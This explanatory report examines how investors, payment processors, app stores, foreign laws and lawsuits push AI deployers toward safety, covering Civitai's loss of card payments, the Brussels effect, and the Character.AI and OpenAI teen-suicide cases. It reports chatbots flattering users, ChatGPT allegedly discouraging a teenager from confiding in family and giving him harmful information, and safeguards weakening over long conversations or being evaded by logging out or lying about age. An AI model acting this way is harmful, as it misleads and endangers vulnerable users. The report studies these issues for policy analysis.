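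Investors may also judge firms before anything goes wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied American non-technology firms around ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They sorted the firms by existing ESG scores, which rate how well a company manages environmental, social and governance risks. Over about two weeks, the shares of the worst-rated fifth fell 2.9% relative to the market's usual pattern, and those of the best-rated fifth rose 1%. The effect was stronger for firms more exposed to AI and came from the social part of the score, especially privacy and data security.

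The result gives firms a reason to stay out of the lowest group but little reason to improve beyond that. The lowest fifth did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle fifth, while differences higher up the scale were small and not statistically significant. ESG scores also rate a firm's general management, so testing a chatbot for a month would probably not change a bank's score.

The poorly rated firms then recovered. Among firms highly exposed to AI, a portfolio that bought the lowest-rated shares and bet against the highest-rated ones returned about 55% over 2023 and 2024. Since analysts hadn't cut their earnings forecasts, Ceccarelli and Wang infer that investors had paid less for the shares because they wanted a higher return for bearing the risk of an AI scandal.

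A lower share price raises a buyer's later returns, but by far too little to explain 55% in two years. A share that costs $100 and pays $8 a year indefinitely returns 8%. If its price falls by 4%, a buyer earns 8.3% a year, and even a 12% fall would add only about one percentage point a year. The poorly rated firms may have earned more from AI than investors expected, in which case weak safeguards hurt their shareholders for only two weeks.

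Investors can also react only to what they know. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors in official filings. Companies disclosed the risk of system failures far more often than the risk of social harm, and disclosure caught up only where someone could hold the company accountable. The share of S&P 500 companies that call AI a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72%, according to AllMind's *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*, which reports figures from the Conference Board, a business research group. But general warnings like these don't help investors tell careful deployers from careless ones.

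Small deployers have no share price. A start-up with an advice app answers to a few private investors, who may care more about growth than safety.

### App stores, payment processors and model providers

Some companies can change a deployer's conduct in days, with no court case or new law, because the deployer can't operate without them. An app store can remove an app, a payment processor can stop a site from taking cards, and the provider of a rented model can switch off access.

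App stores tend to write rules that a reviewer can check by opening the app. Since 2024, Google Play has required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. In November 2025, Apple added a rule that developers must get permission before sharing users' personal data with another company's AI. A reviewer can see whether a report button exists, but can't easily see how often an app gives bad advice or whether anyone reads the reports.

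Model providers set conditions in their usage policies. In October 2025, OpenAI barred customers from using its models to give tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional was involved. A small clinic that rents one of these models has to follow this rule even where no statute requires it. The provider sees the questions and answers, but it can't tell whether a doctor at the clinic read an answer before the patient did, so enforcement depends heavily on complaints and bad publicity.

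Payment processors have the most power over sites that sell directly to the public. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard hold a merchant's bank responsible for what the merchant sells. The bank and its processor earn only a small fee from each sale and can lose money over one bad merchant, so they give up little by dropping one that worries them.

### How Civitai lost its card payments

Civitai is a website where people share AI image generation models and pay to make pictures with them. The technology news outlet 404 Media had repeatedly shown that people used the site to make sexual images of real people without their consent. In January 2025, by Civitai's account, payment processors told it to remove all adult content or lose its ability to take payments. They did not offer stricter moderation as an alternative.

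That spring, Civitai tried to compromise with its card processor. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site banned content depicting incest, self-harm and several fetishes, stopped users from earning money on content showing real people, and made that content harder to find. The processor cut Civitai off anyway, and from 23 May users could no longer buy the site's currency or start a membership by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Civitai told users that the processors still considered it "outside their comfort zone". It kept the new rules because other processors wouldn't open talks without them.

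Civitai banned every model designed to reproduce a real person's likeness. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited new laws in the United States and Europe and the demands of specialist payment firms. The main new American law, the Take It Down Act, had been in force for only a few days. It covers publishing intimate images without consent, not sharing the models that make them, so Civitai went further than the act required.

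The ban removed many harmful tools from one of the main places people went to find them. Tensor.Art, a rival site, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* calls the processors the ultimate arbiters of such content. But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, a much larger platform for sharing AI models. Catenaa's *Civitai Adds Crypto After Card Ban on AI Content* reports that Civitai began accepting cryptocurrency. Civitai later set up a separate site that takes cards and has no adult content.

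The processors' demand only partly matched the harm involved. A rule against sexual images of real people who haven't consented would have covered the images that hurt identifiable victims, but the processors also wanted pictures of invented adults removed. They also seem to have applied their standards unevenly. 404 Media reported that Stripe barred sex workers from its service while handling sales for AI platforms that exploited performers' images. Similar pressure later reached Itch.io, a shop for independent video games, where the link to real victims was much weaker.

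A processor's own exposure to scandal, legal risk and the card networks' rules explains this pattern better, because all three come with adult content in general, whether or not anyone in the picture is real. A more sympathetic explanation is that a processor, like a site's users, can't see how well the site moderates. It can check a ban on all adult content more easily than a promise to moderate better, so a cautious processor may choose the cruder rule even if it cares about victims. Either way, a deployer whose chatbot gives subtly bad medical advice would probably never hear from its processor about it.

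### When flattery sells

Customers sometimes prefer the less safe product even after trying the alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with three chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful.

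*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that flattering answers also increased people's trust in a chatbot and their intention to return to it, and warns that this could reward companies for making chatbots flatter users. But *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, found that some users could no longer trust its judgement of their work. Complaints about lost trust appeared in only about 1.3% of the discussions, and other users said the flattery helped their mental health.

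Public complaints can still lead a company to correct a flattering system. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because users mocked how readily it praised them. The company later said that the small group who tried the update before release had seemed to like it. Its early tests had measured the wrong thing, which was whether people enjoyed a conversation.

Profit and safety conflict most where revenue rises with the time people spend on a product. Suppose an advice app has 200,000 users who each chat for 40 minutes a day, and it earns $1 in advertising for every 1,000 minutes, or about $2.9 million a year. A safeguard that ends conversations when a user seems to be in distress would cut chatting time by 5% and cost the app $146,000 a year. If the safeguard prevents $500,000 of harm a year and the app bears 20% of that harm, it saves the app $100,000. The owner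 would lose $46,000 a year by adding the safeguard, even though the harm prevented is more than three times the lost advertising. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the app bore at least about 29% of the harm.

It is less clear how much harm the extra time does. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which people who chose to use a chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The randomly assigned conditions made no significant difference, so lonely people may have chatted more. Companies can earn money from the extra use whether it causes loneliness or results from it.

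Other ways of charging create different incentives. A company that charges a flat monthly fee for its app pays for the computing power behind every message, so shorter conversations save it money unless they lead users to cancel. A retailer earns nothing from a long chat with its customer service chatbot, so it is more likely to err by ending the conversation early, before a customer with a rash or a faulty heater has reached a person who can help.

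## Do foreign or expected rules raise standards everywhere?

A law can change how a firm behaves in places where it doesn't apply, and even before it applies anywhere. A company that operates in Europe and America may follow the European rule in both because two versions of its product cost more than one. A company may also take precautions early so that legislators see less need for a law.

### One version or several

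The legal scholar Anu Bradford gave the first of these effects its name in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). The EU regulates only its own market, but global companies often find it cheaper to apply the EU's rules everywhere. She explains in *Exporting Standards* (2014) that this involves no coercion of other countries, and gives the example of soft plastic toys, which American children stopped finding in McDonald's meals because of EU rules. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she lists five conditions:

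- The jurisdiction has a consumer market that global firms can't afford to leave.
- Its regulators have the skill and powers to enforce rules.
- Its politicians want strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can go elsewhere.
- Firms find it illegal, impractical or too expensive to treat different markets differently.

The last condition explains why firms apply some rules globally and not others. A global merger, for example, can't go ahead in only some countries. Some firms could run separate versions but prefer not to tell some of their customers that they get less protection.

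Suppose a hotel group uses software to rank job applicants in Europe and the United States. Once the AI Act's postponed duties apply in December 2027, the group will need competent people to oversee the software in Europe. It decides to have a recruiter check each ranking, at $0.50 per application. It can run the same checks in the United States or pay $60,000 a year to maintain a separate American process with its own settings, staff instructions and tests.

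| American applications a year | Cost of extending the European checks | Cost of a separate process | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | One process |
| 80,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | One process |
| 200,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | Two processes |

The two options cost the same at 120,000 applications (60,000 ÷ 0.50). A bigger American business therefore makes the European standard less likely to spread, as Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) point out in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. The risk of lawsuits can make it more likely to spread. If the checks also reduced the expected cost of American discrimination claims by $0.30 per application, extending them would cost a net $0.20 per application, and one process would be cheaper up to 300,000 applications.

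Whether the group extends a precaution beyond Europe also depends on its type. A one-off improvement to the software costs the same however many people apply, so the group has no reason to confine it to Europe. Human checks cost more with every application, so limiting them to Europe saves money. Social media companies face the same problem with content moderation. Facebook employed between 15,000 and 35,000 people to do it, according to a 2021 report that Siegmann and Anderljung cite.

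The group can also stop using the software in Europe. Suppose the software saves $1.50 per application, the checks cost $0.50 per application, and testing, records and training for the European rules cost another $100,000 a year. With 150,000 European applications a year, the group saves $225,000 and spends $175,000, so it keeps the software. With 50,000, it would save $75,000 and spend $125,000, so it goes back to reading applications by hand.

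Before the AI Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that its high-risk class would cover 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market. They expected companies to extend some of the high-risk requirements abroad, such as those on record-keeping and accuracy, particularly for medical devices and some software that manages workers. They thought companies might also extend the EU's chatbot disclosure rules to other countries, since removing the notice might look dishonest, but they saw only a modest chance of this. The Brussels effect can spread only what a rule contains, so even if the Spanish retailer's software company applied the AI Act worldwide, its American customers would be told they were talking to a machine, but nothing in the Act would make the answers safer.

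### Companies that extended European measures, and companies that didn't

The clearest examples of companies extending EU measures beyond the EU come from older internet rules. Google and Facebook applied the EU's voluntary code on illegal hate speech worldwide, according to Siegmann and Anderljung. They think this is easier in a market with a few large firms because no firm falls behind its rivals. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, Microsoft promised the regulation's main rights to consumers everywhere. That spring, Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company's terms to its American company's, which put them beyond the regulation's reach.

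During its 2023 dispute with Italy over ChatGPT, OpenAI introduced some measures only in Italy or Europe and another worldwide. After the Italian data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. It restored access with an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. A few days before restoring access, it had given users everywhere a setting that kept their chats out of training, though it said the ban had not prompted this.

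Cost gives model providers a stronger reason than deployers to keep a single version. In TechTarget's *U.S. could feel effects of EU AI Act as companies comply*, Mia Hoffman of Georgetown University predicts that Americans will benefit from EU protections because training a large model separately for each market costs too much. A deployer can usually give its chatbot different instructions in each country for almost nothing, so cost gives it little reason to apply one standard everywhere.

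Developers rarely mention the AI Act in the documentation they publish with their models. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched the descriptions of more than four million models, datasets and applications on the global platform Hugging Face, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Only 1,394 mentioned the Act. In most of those, developers stated who was responsible for complying, sometimes the user, but not how anyone had complied. A developer can comply without mentioning the Act, and the Act imposes no duties on many of these projects, so the count doesn't measure compliance. But a deployer looking in these descriptions for evidence that a model meets European standards would rarely find any.

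Some companies have withheld products instead. In 2018, a Google museum app that matched users' selfies to paintings left out Illinois and Texas, apparently because of their laws on facial data. In June 2024, Apple held back Apple Intelligence from iPhones in the EU, citing a competition law, and released it there the following spring. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next models that could interpret images in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for those models excluded companies based in the EU, but people there could use products that others had built with them. The New York employer that dropped its hiring tools for jobs in the city but kept them elsewhere made the same choice on a smaller scale.

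These cases don't show how often companies withhold AI products, because companies rarely announce that they have left out a country. The cases also don't show that safety rules were usually the reason. Where a company does withhold a product, the strict rule may protect people in that jurisdiction from the product's risks while denying them its benefits, but it changes nothing for people elsewhere.

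### Acting first to avoid a law

Companies sometimes take precautions to persuade people that a law isn't needed. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, consumers must pay to organise politically, and firms keep them from doing so by giving them part of what they want.

Suppose a law requiring shops to test their chatbots better would prevent $6 million a year of harm to customers from bad advice, and would cost the shops $3 million a year. Consumer groups would have to spend the equivalent of $2 million a year to get the law passed and defend it, so customers would gain $4 million overall, and the groups would campaign. Now suppose that before any campaign, the shops adopt the cheapest tests, which prevent slightly more than $4 million of harm and cost $1.2 million. The law would then prevent less than $2 million of further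 harm, so a campaign would no longer be worth its cost. The shops save $1.8 million a year, and customers end up slightly better off than if the groups had campaigned for the law. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which everyone gains like this, once the costs of influencing policy are counted.

How much the shops do depends on how easily their customers can organise. If a campaign cost $5 million, the shops could avert it by preventing slightly more than $1 million of harm. If it cost more than $6 million, they would have no reason to do anything. Rejected job applicants who don't know that software ranked them, or lonely people who each talk privately to a companion chatbot, would find it hard to organise, so this kind of pressure is unlikely to help them much.

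Maxwell and colleagues tested the model with data on toxic chemical releases, which US federal law requires factories to report publicly. They used membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that releases fell more where membership had grown. The result fits the theory, but growing membership could reduce pollution in other ways. Conservationists may sue polluters, complain to factory managers, or buy from cleaner firms.

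Preventing a law also requires firms to cooperate. If the example had 100 identical shops, each would spend $12,000 a year on the tests and save $30,000 if the law never passed. But one shop's tests would prevent only 1% of the total, too little to change whether consumer groups campaign, so each shop would rather leave the testing to the others. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek strict rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Trade associations therefore have a better chance of preventing a law than a single careful firm does.

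That finding also suggests the outcome could be worse than in the model. Consumers in the model know exactly how much harm the voluntary measures prevent, but real voters may see only that an industry has a programme. A set of AI principles that changes nothing could then persuade them as well as a real safeguard.

The evidence that AI firms act to forestall laws is only suggestive. In July 2023, seven companies that develop AI models, including Google and OpenAI, promised the White House they would test models before release. Congress has passed no general AI safety law since, but it might not have passed one anyway. There seems to be no study of companies that deploy AI comparable to the one on toxic chemicals.

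### What managers do when they hear about regulation

There is better evidence on how expected rules affect managers' plans. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, ran an online experiment with more than a thousand American managers. They randomly gave some of the managers one of four kinds of information:

- a possible general AI law, like the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act
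- rules from the agency for the manager's industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration
- existing law that already applies to AI, such as accident, labour and civil rights law
- data privacy law, like California's.

The managers then rated the importance of five ethical issues and said in how many business processes they would adopt AI the following year. The average was 3.4 processes.

The researchers' Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, reports that all four kinds of information raised the importance managers gave to safety and lowered their intention to adopt AI. Concern about some other issues rose less clearly, and concern about job losses didn't rise at all. The working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, reports that rules from a specific agency reduced adoption less than general ones. A reminder of laws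 already in force also reduced managers' intention to adopt AI, which would be surprising if they were only anticipating new laws. This suggests that some of them hadn't been thinking about liability they already faced.

Managers also divided a hypothetical AI budget. Three of the four kinds of information raised the share for strategy, which averaged about 15%, by two to three percentage points. Managers took most of this increase from the budgets for training existing staff and buying AI packages from vendors. They also planned to hire more managers, but not more technical workers. The budgets don't show whether the firms would have become safer, because a strategy could include a plan for testing chatbots or just a longer policy document.

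The trade-off between concern and adoption was stronger in smaller firms. In the accident model, liability has little effect on a firm with few assets, but the prospect of regulation seems to worry small firms more than large ones, and it mainly led them to plan to use less AI.

The experiment measured what managers said just after reading a short text, not what their firms later did. In practice, a manager also hears from competitors, vendors and a finance director who wants the chatbot launched quickly.

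### When the expected rule recedes

If firms prepare because a rule is coming, some should stop preparing when the rule is delayed. Complying with the European rules would cost the hotel group $175,000 a year, so the 16-month delay saves it about $233,000 if it does nothing in the meantime. It could wait until mid-2027 and still have six months to prepare. The delay might also lead the group to expect another delay or a weaker final rule.

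For several months before the EU AI Act delay became law, European companies did not know whether it would pass. Fazlioglu, a researcher at the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 and that Parliament and the member states reached a deal only on 7 May 2026, less than three months before the original deadline. In January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* that the proposal was slowing companies' investments in compliance and unsettling people who work in AI governance. This is direct evidence of a slowdown, but it comes from a journalist and includes no figures.

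By June, banks were welcoming the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). A bank may welcome a delay without stopping work, perhaps because it wants to finish properly. The law firm Freshfields told businesses that hadn't started substantive work not to treat the delay as an invitation to wait longer. This advice suggests that some businesses were tempted to wait, but it doesn't show how many did.

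The available survey doesn't settle the question. Ethisphere, a company that advises businesses on ethics, asked 134 organisations in June and July 2026 about AI in their ethics and compliance work. It found that 85% had a written AI policy, but only 32% monitored or audited the use of AI tools. Only 2% said regulatory uncertainty held back responsible adoption, and Ethisphere concludes that these teams aren't waiting for the EU. But a team that sees no legal obstacle to using AI may still postpone monitoring until the law requires it. Measuring the effect of the delay would require surveying the same organisations before and after it, and no such survey seems to exist.

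There is even less evidence from the United States. In 2025, Congress dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Nobody seems to have measured whether firms cut back their preparations in response. Measuring this would be hard because states were also delaying their own laws. Colorado, for example, postponed its law on high-risk AI in August 2025, months before the president's order.

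Pressure from customers can continue after a legal deadline moves. In *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, Abhishek Sharma, the founder of Move78 International, predicts that many software vendors outside the EU will first encounter the AI Act when a customer asks them for evidence, and that the delay won't stop these requests. This is most plausible for a vendor whose contract with a bank already requires human oversight, because only the bank can release it from that obligation. A shop that runs its own chatbot and sells to the public has no such contract.

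## What happened with harmful systems that the law treats as low risk?

In most documented cases, companies tightened safety standards for a system that the law treats as low risk only after people had publicly blamed it for harm. The best-documented cases involve chatbots that people use for company or conversation. Families blame two of these services, Character.AI and ChatGPT, for the deaths of teenagers. Each service's owner builds the model and runs the chatbot, so it is both provider and deployer and can change any part of the system.

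### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, many of them made by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used it for months and became attached to a character based on one from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. No American law specifically required the service to check its users' ages or to respond when one was in crisis, and the EU's AI Act wasn't yet in force. The app displayed a notice that the characters' remarks were made up, which is close to what the Act now requires of chatbots.

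His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company on 22 October 2024. Her claims included product liability, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of the court records written for an app maker. Character Technologies announced new safeguards the same day, including a link to a suicide prevention line when a user typed certain phrases, a notice after an hour of continuous use, and changes to the model for under-18s. Two families in Texas sued in December, and within days the company announced a separate model for teenagers and promised tools for parents.

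In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed one claim and removed Google's parent company from the case, but let the rest go ahead. The chatbot's developer had argued that the US constitution's free speech protections barred the whole lawsuit. Conway accepted that the developer could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction matters to deployers because a company can add an age check without changing what its chatbot writes.

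The case settled before a jury heard it, so the speech question remains open. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and the family permanently withdrew the claims on 15 October 2026. Moen reports that the settlement was part of a wider one with many claimants, and its terms are not in the court file.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and given him harmful information, and that nobody intervened even though OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also alleged that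 the company blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology in conversations about self-harm. If so, OpenAI had blocked the kind of output it already expected to be sued over.

On the same day, OpenAI published a post on safeguards it hoped to improve, and admitted that its existing ones worked better in short exchanges and could weaken over a long conversation. A week later it promised parental controls within a month, and launched them on 29 September. A parent who links accounts with a teenager doesn't see the teenager's conversations, but can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off voice and image features, and receive an alert if OpenAI's reviewers think the teenager may be in acute distress.

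The litigation has moved slowly. In January 2026, a judge ordered 13 cases against OpenAI to be coordinated, by the count in Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that a different judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' description of eight of the cases. Five of the eight are over deaths, and three of the people who died were adults, whom a safeguard for teenagers would not have covered.

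On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described relatives still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. One of them, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, sued in October.

### How firm is the causal evidence?

No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, according to Moen. The families have unusually detailed evidence, because chat logs record what the chatbot wrote in the hours before a death, but the logs can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. In its answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It argued that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got round its safeguards in breach of the terms of use.

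Counting deaths among users doesn't show whether a chatbot raises the risk of suicide either. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about nine in every 100,000 Americans aged 14 to 18 died by suicide in 2021. At that rate, if five million teenagers use a chatbot that has no effect on them, about 450 of them will still die by suicide each year. If the chatbot raised the risk by a tenth, there would be 45 more deaths, and nobody could identify which ones from the cases alone. A chatbot could also lower the risk. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% of them said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. This is weak evidence too, because the students chose the app and reported on themselves.

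OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Even a small change in how the chatbot answers them could matter more than any court ruling about one family.

Lawsuits by states partly avoid the problem of causation. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge in the October lawsuits is that the company made unfounded safety claims, including that its app suited children of 12 or 13. In such a case, a state has to prove that the claims misled people, which is easier than proving that the chatbot caused a particular death. A company could respond by making its product safer or by advertising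 its safety less.

### Was it the lawsuits, the publicity or the coming rules?

The dates are close together, which makes the pressures hard to separate.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues, and Character Technologies announces safeguards |
| December 2024 | Texas families sue, and the company announces a model for teenagers |
| 20 May 2025 | Judge Conway lets most of Garcia's claims go ahead |
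| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue, and OpenAI describes planned safeguards |
| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies to explain how they protect children from harm by companion chatbots |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs a companion chatbot law and vetoes a stricter one |
| 28 October 2025 | Two US senators introduce the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors |
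| 29 October 2025 | Character Technologies announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
| 5 November 2025 | New York's companion chatbot law takes effect |
| 25 November 2025 | The Character.AI restriction takes full effect |
| 1 January 2026 | California's law takes effect |
| January 2026 | Character Technologies agrees to settle, OpenAI starts estimating users' ages, and Meta says it will suspend its AI characters for teenagers |

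New York's law requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and to remind users, at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a person. California's law also requires a protocol, along with break reminders and measures against sexually explicit content for users known to be minors. It lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Neither law bans open-ended chat with minors, so Character Technologies went well past the legal minimum when it ended such chat in November 2025. Some of the safeguards it had added a year earlier resemble what the two states later required.

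By the time the ban began, the company had limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day. It explained its decision by citing news reports and questions from regulators about teenagers and AI. This is some evidence that publicity and the prospect of regulation mattered, but the company was facing a wrongful-death case and had good reason not to name it as a motive. The GUARD Act can't have been the trigger, because the company could hardly have planned such a change in a day. The stricter California bill doesn't explain the decision either. It would have barred many companion chatbots for minors, but the governor vetoed it two weeks before the company acted.

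The restriction was also fairly cheap. The company said that fewer than one in ten of its users reported being under 18. If those users brought in a tenth of $40 million in annual revenue, losing them all would cost $4 million a year, probably less than defending and settling a handful of cases over children's deaths. A company that earned most of its revenue from teenagers would have had less financial reason to restrict them.

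The lawsuit against OpenAI and the press coverage came on the same day, so the dates can't show which one prompted OpenAI to add the controls. The dates do suggest that it could have added them sooner. OpenAI promised the controls a week after the lawsuit and released them four weeks later, but ChatGPT had already been available to teenagers for well over two years.

Evidence law may also have affected how quickly the companies acted. American federal courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair as proof that the defendant was careless before, so Character Technologies could add safeguards during Garcia's lawsuit with little risk that she could use them to prove carelessness. California's courts have allowed such evidence in strict product liability claims since 1974, which gives a defendant there a reason to delay, but OpenAI still acted within weeks.

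### Did rivals follow, and did anyone test the safeguards?

Meta later adopted stricter rules, also under pressure. In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it, then restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance. In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide until it had a new version with parental controls. Elon Musk's company xAI had moved in the opposite direction, adding a flirtatious animated companion to its Grok app in July 2025.

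Journalists soon found weaknesses in the new safeguards. In October 2025, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler got round ChatGPT's parental controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. When he tested the alert to parents with a conversation about self-harm, it took about a day to arrive. In December, reporters for CBS's *60 Minutes* easily reached the adult version of Character.AI by lying about their age, and could chat there for as long as they liked. When they wrote that they wanted to die, a link to help appeared, but they could dismiss it.

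OpenAI tested its updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. In October 2025, it reported that the model gave the desired kind of answer in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. The same month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that the earlier version of GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 53% of 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs, compared with 43% for the older GPT-4o.

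The two tests used different prompts and different versions of the model, and the campaign group reached the model through the interface that OpenAI sells to developers, where ChatGPT's additional protections don't apply. The group's result is therefore less informative about ChatGPT but more informative about other deployers. A firm that rents the model for its own app gets the model's training, but has to provide its own parental controls, age estimates and staff to review alerts.

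Longer conversations remain a weak point for chatbots. In November 2025, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and a Stanford psychiatry laboratory reported tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots handled direct mentions of suicide fairly well in short exchanges, but missed warning signs spread over longer, more realistic conversations. OpenAI had admitted the same fault in August. These tests did not measure whether fewer users came to harm.

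### A bankrupt company's safeguards

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" in a court filing quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that its chief executive made a similar statement to the press and that Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property. A year earlier, Disney had ordered the company to remove chatbots based on Disney characters, partly because some of them exposed children to sexual conversations.

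The bankruptcy shows how severe the effects of liability can be, but the company's own account doesn't separate the effect of the lawsuits from the expense of running a service that many people used for free. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company promised users that it would keep the platform open while it looked for a buyer and close it if no suitable bid came. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reports that the court approved the bidding procedures on 4 November.

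Neither outcome guarantees that the safeguards will last. The November 2025 restriction was a company policy, and nothing identified in the two states' statutes stops a new owner from reversing it. If the platform closes, its users will look elsewhere, and some rivals have weaker checks. Those rivals may also lack a wealthy partner to help compensate victims. Google reportedly paid Character Technologies $2.7 billion in 2024 for a licence and the return of its founders, and it was a defendant in the lawsuits. Google's involvement may help explain why so many families could settle.

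### The European Commission's first review

Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to assess every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, which gives it a regular chance to identify harms that the lists leave out. The Commission completed its first assessment on 20 May 2026 and proposed no amendment to either list (European Commission, *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026).

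It drew on three kinds of evidence. Most member states that expressed a view said it was too early to change anything, since the high-risk rules hadn't begun to apply. A public consultation received 547 responses, of which about a fifth suggested adding to the high-risk list and just over a tenth suggested new bans. Staff also sorted 3,791 incidents from an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitor, which gathers them mostly from news reports.

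One member state and a number of respondents asked about chatbots that offer emotional support or companionship. The Commission's answer depends on how a company describes and builds the chatbot:

- If the company markets it as treating a mental health condition, medical device law probably applies, with strict controls.
- If it manipulates users or exploits their vulnerability and causes significant harm, the Act may already ban it.
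- If it is designed to recognise emotions, it may count as high-risk.
- Otherwise, it will usually fall outside every high-risk use on the list, and the Act requires little more than a notice that the user is talking to a machine.

The Commission suggested that this notice might reduce some of the risk and said that data protection law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, offer further protection. It promised to monitor companion and support chatbots closely before considering a change. A notice does little for someone who knows a character is artificial and has grown attached to it anyway, as could happen to Character.AI's early users. Data protection law has had more effect. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million, partly because it had no working age check.

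The review also gives companies an incentive, which the Commission didn't discuss, to call their chatbots wellbeing tools. A company that does so can avoid medical device law and the cost of proving that its chatbot helps, even if users talk to the chatbot about the same problems.

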